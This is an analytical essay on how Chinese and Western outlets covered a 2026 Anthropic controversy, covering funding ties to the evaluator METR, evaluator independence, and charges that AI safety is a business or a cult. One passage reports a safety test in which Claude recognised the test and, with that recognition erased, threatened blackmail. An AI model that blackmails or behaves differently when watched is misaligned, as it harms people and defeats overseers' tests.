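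Three days later ifeng carried ifanr's article, *Anthropic大瓜被扒出：“AI灭世”背后，居然是一门生意？* (2026) ("Big Anthropic scandal dug up: is there really a business behind 'AI will destroy the world'?"). The headline presents the business theory as a question, but the article soon says that Bass had found a "huge conspiracy" (巨大的阴谋), a term Bass does not use. It also says that Bass posted "yesterday", but he had posted five days earlier, so ifeng may have received the article late.

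ifanr repeats far more of the figures than QbitAI and is more accurate than Bass about two of them. It describes the $7.7 billion as a "theoretical upper limit" (理论上限), and it says only that Moskovitz gave the shares to "some non-profit vehicle". It is less accurate about Amodei, who offered METR as one example of an evaluator. In ifanr's account, he named METR as *the* evaluator.

ifanr also changes what Coxon said, reporting that he complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to realise how powerful AI was. His actual complaint was worse for the companies. He wrote that some people inside Anthropic sincerely believed AI could kill everyone before 2030 and yet went on building it, as another Chinese outlet, 字母榜, reported in October. QbitAI left Coxon out and began its story with Amodei's essay.

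After setting out Bass's argument, ifanr reports the objections of other users. They said they had found no grant made directly to METR by Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, and that even if METR had taken such money, this would not make its evaluations fraudulent. ifanr then asks how much an evaluator should disclose, and whether friendships, job changes and free computing power count as conflicts of interest.

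Both outlets left out Bass's remarks about China and his demand that Congress investigate. Bass wrote that "China is keeping messaging tight", which he thought explained why people there are so optimistic about AI. He also warned that Anthropic might create hysteria until American AI slowed down "and China wins". The outlets may have cut these lines for length, but a mainland editor would also have good reason to avoid the suggestion that Chinese optimism comes from controlled messaging. Without the remarks about China, Chinese readers could not tell that Bass attacked Anthropic partly because he wanted the United States to beat China.

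### Where METR's money comes from

QbitAI and ifanr seem to contradict each other about METR. QbitAI, citing Bass, reports that Moskovitz said "they" had funded METR and Redwood Research, while ifanr reports that nobody could find the grant to METR. Moskovitz's statement is plainly right about Redwood, but it is probably right about METR only if it includes money that passed through other organisations.

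METR publishes a list of its donors, and neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures is on it. The list includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute, people who work at Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organisation TED. The grant was for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems (RAND, *Canary*). METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million was for METR.

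Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces two indirect funding routes from Coefficient to METR. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began before becoming a separate organisation. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits, "I can't prove that".

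Moskovitz could have meant either route. A direct gift is also possible, because METR's list ends with "many others". On the public evidence, ifanr's objectors are right that no one has shown such a grant, but so is Bass in saying that some of Moskovitz's money has probably reached METR.

Bass could have found a better argument in METR's own list of donors. The list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Eric Schmidt, whose family's philanthropy runs Schmidt Sciences, invested in it. Jane Street was among the buyers of FTX's stake in Anthropic. So several of METR's supporters have a stake in Anthropic or work for a firm that does. This tie is more direct than the one that made Bass famous, and finding it doesn't require tracing money through RAND. It doesn't show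 that any of these supporters tried to influence METR's work.

### The tax forms of a fund with many donors

Bass cited the tax returns of the National Philanthropic Trust as evidence that money flows through the network. ifanr reports that in one financial year the trust gave $78.82 million to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, $61.65 million to RAND and $14.42 million to FAR AI, a safety research group. These sums total about $155 million, and ifanr's summary treats all of it as money channelled to METR.

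The trust mostly manages donor-advised funds. A donor gives it cash or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The trust then makes the grants in its own name. It made more than 22,000 grants that year on behalf of many donors. Its tax return lists who received each grant but not which donor recommended it, so nobody can use the return to trace the $155 million to Moskovitz.

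There is some circumstantial evidence for the connection, since Open Philanthropy recorded its own grants to FAR AI and RAND, so the recipients fit Moskovitz's known interests. But they also fit other donors' interests, because RAND studies everything from health insurance to nuclear weapons, and Founders Pledge also supports work on climate change and global poverty. The tax return is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Bass's theory. If Good Ventures held the Anthropic shares, the grants they paid for should appear in its returns, not in those of an unrelated trust.

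The money for journalism is easier to follow. Coefficient made three grants to the Tarbell Center between November 2024 and July 2025, of $816,000, $2.888 million and $1.588 million, for a total of about $5.3 million. This is a direct link, and readers of an article by a Tarbell fellow should know about it. But it is unclear how much of the alarm in September 2026 the grants explain. Coxon published his resignation post himself, and it had been viewed more than 170 million times by ifanr's count, compared with 136 million for the post announcing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

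### How independent METR is

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does use "significant free tokens" from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. It cannot take donations from employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, and it has a policy on conflicts of interest. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Two searches found no reply from METR to Bass.

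Some of these rules are fairly new. In an earlier appeal for donations, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing its free access to models as an example. METR has since stopped accepting gifts from these employees, but it still depends on free access to models.

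Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, and that the ones METR uses are worth millions of dollars. METR would find it very hard to test a model without them, and a company could stop supplying them. A safety inspector also needs access to the factory, and few people would call that access a bribe, but METR's access is more troubling because Anthropic grants it rather than a regulator.

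Gyges's strongest objections concern METR's personal ties and its lack of power over Anthropic, and have little to do with money. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior posts at Coefficient. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. It also has no legal power over Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors because they work for the government. Gyges is too harsh in calling Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie", since Amodei used it to explain how embedding works. But the comparison does make the arrangement sound stricter than it is.

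Anthropic has since tried to set its own definition of an independent evaluator. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team was starting work inside the company and that METR would publish its results. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard, though its donors might not. Anthropic can still remove confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had done so within weeks.

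Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported on 19 September that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to afford losing Anthropic as a client, but Anthropic would still be paying its own evaluator, which is the arrangement Bass wrongly attributed to METR.

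### Whether alarm pays

Even if Bass is right about where the money goes, the loop works only if public alarm makes Anthropic more valuable. Burry's point about hype is the simplest reason to think it does, and 字母榜, a Chinese business-media outlet, partly agrees. Its article *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) ("Anthropic puts up 320.8 billion yuan: is it paying the bill for AI-apocalypse talk?") calls the doom narrative a signboard that Anthropic once used to prove how advanced it was. It also notes that Anthropic released three new models in the weeks after Amodei's essay, the first ten days later.

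But 字母榜 argues that by October Anthropic's warnings had begun to hurt its business. In August the technology investor Gavin Baker had complained that Amodei's talk of danger was turning Americans against AI and data centres. On 14 October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's public pension funds, asked Anthropic to suspend its share sale. He cited its warnings and argued that a company calling for slower AI should be equally cautious about going public. Four days later, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, to a charitable fund that would help with AI's effects on society, including lost jobs. Shareholders still had to approve the donation.

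Amodei's behaviour in front of investors is more telling. On the day Levine wrote his letter, Anthropic held a meeting for people who might buy its shares. According to 字母榜, Amodei still emphasised safety but did not mention human extinction, even though investors would be the obvious audience if such talk were a sales pitch. Anthropic's draft prospectus did warn of existential danger, and had about 80 pages on risks of all kinds and 48 on the business. But companies list risks in prospectuses largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either hype or sincerity.

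Some of Burry's other arguments are stronger than others. A general slowdown would suit a company in the lead, and Amodei said openly that he wanted to keep America's lead. But Karpf notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business had more ground to make up, also responded favourably to the plan. The suspicion that the companies wanted an excuse for stalled progress looks weaker now, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

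The people in the supposed loop have also behaved in ways that Bass's theory does not predict. He argues that they cannot afford to hurt Anthropic. Yet Moskovitz, whose gift is supposed to drive the loop, said on the day of the listing that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". That same day more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's offices and demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI without human direction. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A donor who keeps his shares loses little by criticizing the company, so Moskovitz's words prove less than a sale would. But the ban the protesters demanded would directly damage Anthropic's business.

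Bass says that Coxon himself is a product of the feedback loop. The best evidence for this is in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, which cites a $20,159 scholarship that Good Ventures reportedly gave Coxon in 2022. Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for building human-level AI, concedes that the exact figure is now "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public. He thinks Coxon's fears are sincere but that a network of activists helped stage the resignation.

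The scholarship suggests that Coxon moved in effective altruist circles before he trained large models, which corrects a common version of the story in which an ordinary programmer suddenly took fright at his own work. But it is poor evidence that money explains what he did. He reportedly left Anthropic two months before his shares were due to vest, and even a modest holding in a company heading for a trillion-dollar listing would probably have been worth far more than $20,159. Fortune (2026) raised a more useful objection, which applies regardless of who paid for his studies, that Coxon had not offered enough evidence for such a frightening claim.

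ifanr ends with a broader complaint, that predictions of AI doom can never really lose. If models become more capable, the danger is growing. If no disaster happens, the warnings worked. If governments regulate, the warnings were right, and if they don't, the safety groups need more money. This is a fair criticism of vague warnings, but Amodei's essay was more specific. In September 2026 he said that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet. Evaluators can test for such an ability without waiting for an attack, and by September 2027 readers will be able to judge whether he exaggerated.

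## The view that AI safety is the creed of a closed community

Bass thought money held the AI safety world together, while other critics point to shared beliefs and friendships. They describe a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that developed a doctrine about the end of the world, trained and housed its own converts, found rich patrons and finally founded Anthropic. The WeChat account 心智观察所 makes the fullest version of this argument in Chinese. It also calls the movement a cult, says it has a racist core and likens its rise to the path that led from an occult order in Vienna to Heinrich Himmler. The friendships are real and some of them create conflicts of interest, but the evidence for the harsher charges is much weaker.

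### The series 起底Anthropic

心智观察所's series has at least five parts. The third is the Gatsby article on 虎嗅网, and the fifth appeared on NetEase. Searches did not find the first two parts, but the third summarizes the second as an exposé of how the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky used new technical concepts to package "a white racist core" (白人种族主义内核).

On 4 December Huxiu carried two articles from another series with almost the same name, 起底硅谷最邪乎的万亿巨头 Anthropic ("Digging up Anthropic, Silicon Valley's weirdest trillion-dollar giant"), by the account 无限研究所 ("Infinite Research Institute"). They are also numbered as parts two and three, and are mostly about personalities.

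心智观察所 starts its account in 2008, when Dario Amodei was a doctoral student in physics at Princeton and came across Holden Karnofsky's blog for GiveWell. A year later he gave $10,000 through GiveWell to health charities in Africa. The article rejects the usual business story, in which Amodei and his sister Daniela quarrelled with Sam Altman and founded a company in 2021.

The rest of the argument has four steps. The first is that the community has a private language. In the Sequences, a long series of essays on LessWrong, Yudkowsky promised young programmers that training in probability would free them from the biases of ordinary people. His *Harry Potter* fan fiction, whose hero reasons like a scientist, brought in many more. One of the community's terms is "pivotal act" (关键行动), a drastic step that the first people to build a safe AI could take to stop everyone else from building an unsafe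 one. Yudkowsky's extreme example was nanotechnology that melts every graphics processor in the world. In a 2023 *TIME* article, he called for an international ban on advanced AI, which countries could enforce with military strikes on illegal computing clusters.

心智观察所 calls this a Silicon Valley version of *The Dark Forest*, Liu Cixin's novel in which civilisations destroy one another on sight because none can trust the others. It adds that Liu's hero at least faced real aliens, while Yudkowsky's enemy does not exist yet. The comparison suits the pivotal act better than the ban, because Yudkowsky's ban would start with an agreement, and nobody in Liu's universe can make one.

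In the second step, the community moves offline. From 2012 to 2020, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley held about 60 workshops of four or five days each. Around 2016, the Amodeis and Karnofsky shared a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, and Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the same circle.

Karnofsky supplies the third step, respectability. He started GiveWell with about $300,000, mostly from former colleagues at Bridgewater, and won over Cari Tuna, who joined its board in 2011. 心智观察所 compares him to Gatsby because it thinks he would do anything to rise. Its best evidence is that in December 2007 he posed as an ordinary user of MetaFilter, asked about GiveWell, and then praised it from another account without mentioning that he had founded it. GiveWell's board removed him as executive director and docked his pay by $5,000, though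 he was back in charge within a year. The episode reflects badly on him, but the board's response is also evidence that people around him would punish him publicly.

The last step in this account is funding. Yudkowsky had met future funders on the Extropians' mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology gathered in the 1990s. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for his institute in 2000, the investor Peter Thiel supported it from about 2005, and Jaan Tallinn later did too. Dustin Moskovitz's money came through Karnofsky. Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large funding round, which in this account links the mailing list to the company.

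This view is weakest at explaining why Karnofsky and Amodei came to worry about AI. In 2012 neither believed Yudkowsky's doctrine, as 心智观察所 itself reports, yet by 2015 Karnofsky's organisation had published a report on AI risk with Amodei as scientific adviser. Friends may have converted them, but Amodei had also seen new evidence. According to the third part of 无限研究所's series on 虎嗅网, while working on AI at Baidu, the Chinese search company, he noticed that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, an effect now called the scaling law. That could have led him to worry about AI without LessWrong's influence.

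### How closed the circle was

According to 无限研究所, more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived in the shared house at some point. But the house was open to people who disagreed. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked with Daniela at the payments company Stripe, was a frequent visitor. In 2016 he argued there with Dario and Karnofsky, because he wanted to tell the public about AI's promise and they wanted to be careful and inform the government first. He later became one of the Amodeis' main rivals.

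无限研究所 notes in its second part that Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote most of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour, was briefly married to William MacAskill. The marriage, which ended years ago, shows who her friends were at Oxford but little about how Anthropic makes decisions.

Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that a few people keep control. The WeChat account 动察Beating describes it in *Anthropic伪人公司* ("Anthropic, the company of fake humans"), a mocking article that introduces the founders with verses from Genesis. Seven founders, including both Amodeis, Kaplan and Olah, hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so no other shareholder can outvote them as long as they agree. 动察Beating also reports that Anthropic dropped its firm promise not to train models that might be catastrophic, and that Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, acknowledged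 pushing for the change. This supports the idea of a small circle that trusts its own judgement, but it fits less well with the idea of a creed, since the group weakened one of its own rules.

### The charge that the movement is a cult

心智观察所 opens its account of LessWrong by saying that every successful modern cult begins with jargon that makes its followers feel superior. Its word for "cult", 邪教, is harsher than the English one. It is the legal term in China for banned religious groups such as Falun Gong, and organising one can be a crime, so a reader in China may take the word as an accusation of lawbreaking.

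心智观察所 uses stronger language than its evidence supports. It says that CFAR's workshops removed "cognitive and emotional resistance" and that the plain word for this is brainwashing (洗脑), but it quotes nobody who attended. Karnofsky's 2012 essay against funding Yudkowsky's institute is also hard to reconcile with a cult, because he published it on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own forum. He wrote that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed.

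Western critics also speak of a cult, and Torres, one of these critics, has had closer contact with the movement. In 2019 a colleague at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk told Torres that the movement was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first but came to agree within months. Three days after the Gatsby article appeared on Huxiu, a British magazine published *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026), whose summary refers to the Amodeis' "pious claims". No evidence shows that the Chinese and Western writers borrowed from one another.

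Torres groups the Extropians, Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists with three other schools under the acronym TESCREAL, and 心智观察所 traces a path from mailing list to Anthropic through the same groups. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) writes that "TESCREAL folks" appear to have coordinated the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The label is useful for tracing who influenced whom, but it is misleading when a critic treats the seven schools as one organisation, because their members disagree about basic matters, such as whether anyone should build advanced AI.

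### Ian Duncan's essay on Huxiu

Two months before the Gatsby article, Huxiu's staff translated a long American essay, Ian Duncan's "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", as 性、AI与末日浩劫. Duncan covers much of the same history, including LessWrong, the fan fiction, CFAR and Thiel, but gives far more evidence.

Some of the AI safety community's practices do resemble religion. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people, many from organisations that build AI or try to contain it, filled a Berkeley concert hall for the Secular Solstice. A choir of 28 sang about humanity's past and uncertain future while the organisers turned off the chandeliers one by one. Raymond Arnold, who started the ritual with 19 friends in New York in 2011, calls himself the community's "village priest". At the darkest point of the evening he told the audience he thought they were not going to make it.

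Duncan also reports that former participants accuse CFAR of manipulating them psychologically, and that a violent splinter group, the Zizians, has been linked to six killings. In some circles, Duncan writes, friendships, sexual relationships and jobs in AI overlap so much that a person who breaks with one may lose the others. These are serious reasons to worry about people inside the community. But a few violent members are weak evidence about thousands of others, and even weaker evidence about what AI can do.

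心智观察所 looks for a hidden doctrine, whereas Duncan describes a tangle of friends, funders and partners who also work for the organisations that ask the public to trust them on AI, not a secret society plotting over dinner. In Huxiu's summary, the evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances and have no rules on conflicts of interest. Duncan accepts that Coxon may be sincere, and ends by asking for compulsory declarations of interests, independent replication and outside oversight.

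This is the most useful version of the view in Chinese, because people can act on it. Suppose METR reports that a model can copy itself to another computer. If university researchers with no friends at METR or Anthropic repeat the test and get the same result, it doesn't matter who shared a house with whom. Declarations would help with judgements that no one can replicate, such as an estimate of the chance of human extinction, because readers could at least see who was making them. METR already has a policy on conflicts of interest, so it is too sweeping to describe the circle as having no rules.

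### The racism charge and Himmler

心智观察所's charge of racism rests partly on Bostrom, and it has some basis. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' list, he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in January 2023. The third part of the series instead cites his worry about "dysgenic pressures" (负向优生压力), the idea that less intelligent people might have more children and gradually make humanity less capable. Bostrom did discuss this in a 2002 paper on existential risks, but he thought the process was much too slow to matter before technology overtook it.

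None of this is evidence about Yudkowsky, and the case for taking AI risk seriously doesn't depend on any claim about race. A system that escapes its operators' control is as dangerous to people in Lagos or Chengdu as to people in Berkeley.

American writers had made related charges earlier. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares Thiel's wish to transform the human body with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists, who favoured particular groups such as white people. Duncan focuses on the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote approvingly of white nationalist publications. Yarvin posted in the Rationalists' forums before starting his own blog, and by 2011 LessWrong's yearly survey included a question about whether he had influenced members, which shows that some of them read him but not that they agreed with him.

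The Himmler analogy starts from Ariosophy, an occult racial doctrine in Vienna before the First World War. One of its leaders, Jörg Lanz von Liebenfels, published *Ostara*, a magazine that ranked people by race, and founded an order of "New Templars" with a ruined castle and white robes. 心智观察所 writes that professors laughed at them much as East Coast intellectuals laughed at the geeks of Berkeley in 2012. It warns that such sects can become useful to the state when an empire is in crisis and its rulers' old ideology fails. Huxiu's summary explicitly likens Amodei's move to OpenAI and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic to the meeting of Ariosophy with Himmler, the head of the SS.

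This comparison fails even on its own terms. Buying shares in a company is nothing like what Himmler did. Shared houses and odd rituals prove very little, since 心智观察所 itself notes that the Viennese milieu was also full of vegetarians and nudists. The US government has not adopted the supposed sect, and in September 2026 it was denouncing effective altruism in official posts. According to Duncan, the idea that did reach the White House was Yarvin's hostility to democracy, which Vice President JD Vance has acknowledged as an influence. Thiel, who funded both Yarvin and Yudkowsky, now counts Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates among the "legions of the Antichrist".

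### "More like a religious leader"

In Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), an investor in Anthropic says that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The line comes from a profile of Amodei in The Information, an American technology news site. Z Finance translated the full profile into Chinese, added an introduction, and published it on 9 August 2026.

The quotation appears three times on the page, once in the introduction and twice in the translation. The translation attributes it first to "an Anthropic investor" and later to "an important investor", but all three seem to be the same remark by one anonymous investor.

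The investor was complaining about business. At a private meeting, a director had suggested an advertising campaign about AI's promise for medicine, and Amodei refused because he thought the survival of humanity was at stake. Another investor wrote in private notes that Amodei might not really care about making money. Z Finance presents this worry as fact in its headline, which claims he has "no interest at all in making money" (对赚钱毫无兴趣). If the investors are right, his warnings look less like a sales pitch, since some of the people who stand to profit most want him to stop making them.

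A former OpenAI executive told The Information that Amodei's safety team there felt like a "priesthood" (祭司集团). In 2019 the team worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, might match human abilities, and this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. Amodei's teams also kept much of their code and many of their chat channels private at a company that normally shared both. This is stronger evidence of a closed group than a shared house, although fear of leaking dangerous research would also explain the secrecy.

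观察者网 (Guancha), a Shanghai news site, made a similar change on 1 November to the headline of an article it translated from *MIT Technology Review*, by Will Douglas Heaven. Guancha gives the original title as a request for the real Anthropic to show itself, but its own headline says that Anthropic dresses up its trillion-dollar ambition in the name of a "saviour" (救世主). The headline is a fair summary, because Heaven accuses Anthropic of presenting itself as the only company fit to control a dangerous technology, but Guancha added the religious word.

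### What Coxon warned of

Huxiu's translation of Duncan quotes Coxon's resignation letter as saying that the people who make AI sincerely believe it may wipe out all of humanity by the end of this century (本世纪末). 字母榜's version gives the date as before 2030 and attributes the belief only to some people at one company.

Neither outlet prints Coxon's English sentence, but 字母榜's date is more likely to be right. If he wrote "by the end of the decade", 字母榜 converted the phrase to a year correctly and someone at Huxiu wrote "century" instead of "decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed within hours that colleagues held such beliefs, and put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above one in ten. A ten-year estimate would be odd support for a warning about 2100. Still, Duncan may have made the mistake himself.

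The error makes Coxon look stranger than he was. He gave up his unvested shares, and more than twenty members of Congress called for action. Both seem extreme if the danger mostly threatens people not yet born, and a reader who has just learned about the solstice choir may attribute them to religious fervour. If the danger is expected before 2030, both are easier to understand, even for someone who thinks the fear is wrong. The earlier date also lets readers check in January 2030 whether the claim came true.

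Hubinger's estimate is also misattributed. Huxiu's summary of 动察Beating's article on the mistreatment of Claude credits it to the researcher who resigned and says that Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed. This makes the most striking number in the story seem to come from a former employee, although Hubinger was still a senior employee at Anthropic.

### Worry without membership

Amodei rejects the religious label, and in an essay published in January 2026 he asked readers to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. 动察Beating replies that Anthropic's own staff resemble believers more than anyone, because that same month the company apologised to Claude in its constitution for any suffering it might have caused. But Anthropic also writes in the constitution that Claude's moral status is deeply uncertain, and its own specialist puts the chance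 that Claude is conscious at about 15%. This uncertainty counts against the comparison, since people who follow a creed are usually surer of their beliefs.

Both Amodeis also say they are not effective altruists, and a longtime colleague told The Information that Dario doesn't fit such labels. Some employees who joined expecting armchair philosophers were surprised to find ambitious engineers. The denials are only partly convincing, because people can share a movement's values without using its name. 动察Beating describes an experiment in which Claude gave $4,000 to AI safety, animal welfare and fighting global poverty, all causes that effective altruists favour.

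A stronger reply is that many people fear AI without belonging to this circle. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who care about AI but not about effective altruism. Most people she knows in the field work on narrow problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. She calls those who put the chance of extinction above 50% a loud minority, and notes that MacAskill found their best-known book disappointing. Olvera belongs to the movement and is describing her own acquaintances. Critics could also use her admission that many in the loud minority probably believe the risk is smaller but express certainty to make people act.

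In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns of human extinction and attacks utilitarianism, the philosophy behind much of effective altruism. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much happiness in the universe as possible, might risk human extinction to fill it with blissful AIs. Hendrycks himself works in AI safety, as head of the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups whose lobbying Bordelon reported on. Pope Leo XIV is clearly from outside the field. According to 无限研究所, his May 2026 encyclical denied that machines can be conscious, warned that AI could bring a new kind of slavery and called for cutting AI back as countries cut back nuclear weapons.

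心智观察所 has itself raised a safety concern. Four months before the Gatsby article, it discussed an Anthropic paper on Claude's internal states in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic的最新研究，真的说明Claude有内心世界吗？* (2026) ("Does Anthropic's latest research really show that Claude has an inner world?"). It accused Anthropic of using talk of consciousness to make its product seem special, but took one experiment very seriously. In a safety test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail someone, Claude's internal activity showed that it had recognised the test before it wrote anything. When the researchers erased that recognition, Claude threatened blackmail. 心智观察所 concluded that existing tests may measure how well a model takes tests and not its real values, and complained that Anthropic had played this down.

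## The view that the real contest is over who defines danger

Some writers argue that whoever decides what counts as dangerous also gains a say in who manages the danger, and that a small group of Americans is deciding this without the public. Chinese commentators often call such an advantage discourse power (话语权). Because the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is sincere, it avoids the hard-to-prove claims about motives made by critics who call AI safety a fraud, a business or a creed. These writers are right that AI companies still have a great deal of control over their own supervision, but they are less convincing about how the companies got that control. Official Chinese publications also treat the danger itself more seriously than many of them do.

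### Zhou Zhou's essay

The fullest version of this view is an English essay, Zhou Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026), which the newsletter China Tech Bite published on 5 October. Zhou argues that both sides of the American quarrel want authority over the rules, and that the quarrel was never really about how fast AI should develop. A Chinese original probably exists, because the picture in the essay still has the label 图片 ("picture") and a caption laid out as on WeChat, but none has turned up. Without it, it is impossible to compare the wording or tell whether mainland readers saw the essay.

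Zhou argues that whoever defines and manages a risk "accumulates governance power", and that the investors in powerful AI, the companies that build it and the funders of research into its dangers belong to one small network. The public, in Zhou's view, has no part in the decision and can only "believe them when they accelerate, or believe them when they hit the brakes".

For the second claim, Zhou relies on Kevin Bass's map of the funding loop but uses it more cautiously than Bass does. Zhou asks who pays for authoritative knowledge about AI, who supplies the models that researchers study, and who benefits when a government can't decide anything without a particular definition of risk. Answering these questions doesn't require proving a conspiracy. ifanr had made a similar point in September, writing that Bass was trying to show that one circle helps raise the alarm and then receives the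 budgets and the power to referee (裁判权).

Zhou's main example of the first claim is Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted narrow exemptions for specific discussions about safety. Someone would have to distinguish these from discussions about keeping prices high, and the companies would know far more than the officials checking them. Zhou concludes that AI developers "would also help design the very system meant to constrain it".

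American writers had independently reached much the same conclusion. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Matt Stoller warned in his newsletter that the more immediate danger was letting AI's builders decide how they are governed. ScheerPost republished his article the following week as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026). *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) accepts that the movement has grown too close to AI companies but wants "humanists" to lead the opposition to AI instead. Someone who accepts Zhou's account of a small network can therefore conclude that AI needs stricter opponents without concluding that its dangers are invented.

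### Jensen Huang's remark

Zhou is as critical of the optimists as of the people issuing warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had been attacking talk of AI doom for years. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (July 2026), he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged Washington not to base policy on "science fiction".

On 10 September, at a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco, Huang asked, "What better way to create demand than by manufacturing a problem?" Zhou takes this as a hint that panic about AI and cybersecurity was creating a market for new products. Zhou adds that Huang had a motive too. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centres, so a slowdown in AI would threaten more than nine-tenths of its sales.

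The next day, the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经 (Yicai) gave more of the context. Huang had said that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use, because AI speeds up both programming and attacks on code, so companies will need more AI security tools. In this version the attacks are real, so Huang's remark sounds like a joke about his own industry, which sells both the problem and the remedy, and Zhou's reading looks too harsh. But Yicai also encouraged the harsher reading by posting the item under a hashtag about whether AI safety was "fear marketing" (恐惧营销).

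The same short item contains an early case of a mistranslation. It reports that researchers think AI may "kill everyone" by the end of this century. Huxiu gave the same date a week later in its translation of Ian Duncan's essay on Jacob Coxon. Because the wrong date was already circulating in Chinese, it is less likely that Duncan introduced it.

### Trump's call

On 14 September, President Trump called Huang while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told the audience that the recent talk of AI escaping control was a hoax. He also compared data centres to "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years", by Zhou's account, and said that China would gain if America slowed down.

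Reports of Huang's reply differ. Zhou writes that he thanked Trump for "seeing through the trick". The WeChat account 商隐社 (Shangyinshe), in an article on Huxiu, quotes him as saying, "You're right, we won't let that happen", and adds in brackets that "that" means an AI slowdown. 观察者网 (Guancha) attributes to Huang the remark that robots will not rule the world, which Zhou and 商隐社 attribute to Trump.

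The bracket in 商隐社's version matters most, because it has Huang promising the president that the industry will not slow down. Without it, "that" could equally mean a takeover by robots, and Huang would be promising to keep AI under control. Still, 商隐社 and Zhou both report Trump's remark about China, so their readers learned the administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown. 硅谷101's introduction later left that reason out.

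Guancha's writer, who uses the name 世界科先声, admits that the call was partly political theatre but takes Huang's reasoning seriously. Huang says that people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% are making the number up. His favourite example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would surpass radiologists within five years. Ten years later there were more jobs for radiologists than ever, and the forecast may have worsened a shortage of radiologists by discouraging students. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts that AI will be safe.

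世界科先声 then offers a cultural explanation. Western stories such as Prometheus and Frankenstein treat technology as a transgression, while Chinese legends praise Suiren (燧人氏), who taught people to make fire, and Yu the Great (大禹), who tamed the floods. It says Huang's practical attitude fits the Chinese tradition. This contrast explains little, because Huang has spent his career in California, Hinton's forecast was optimistic about the technology, and Chinese regulators have warned that people could lose control of AI.

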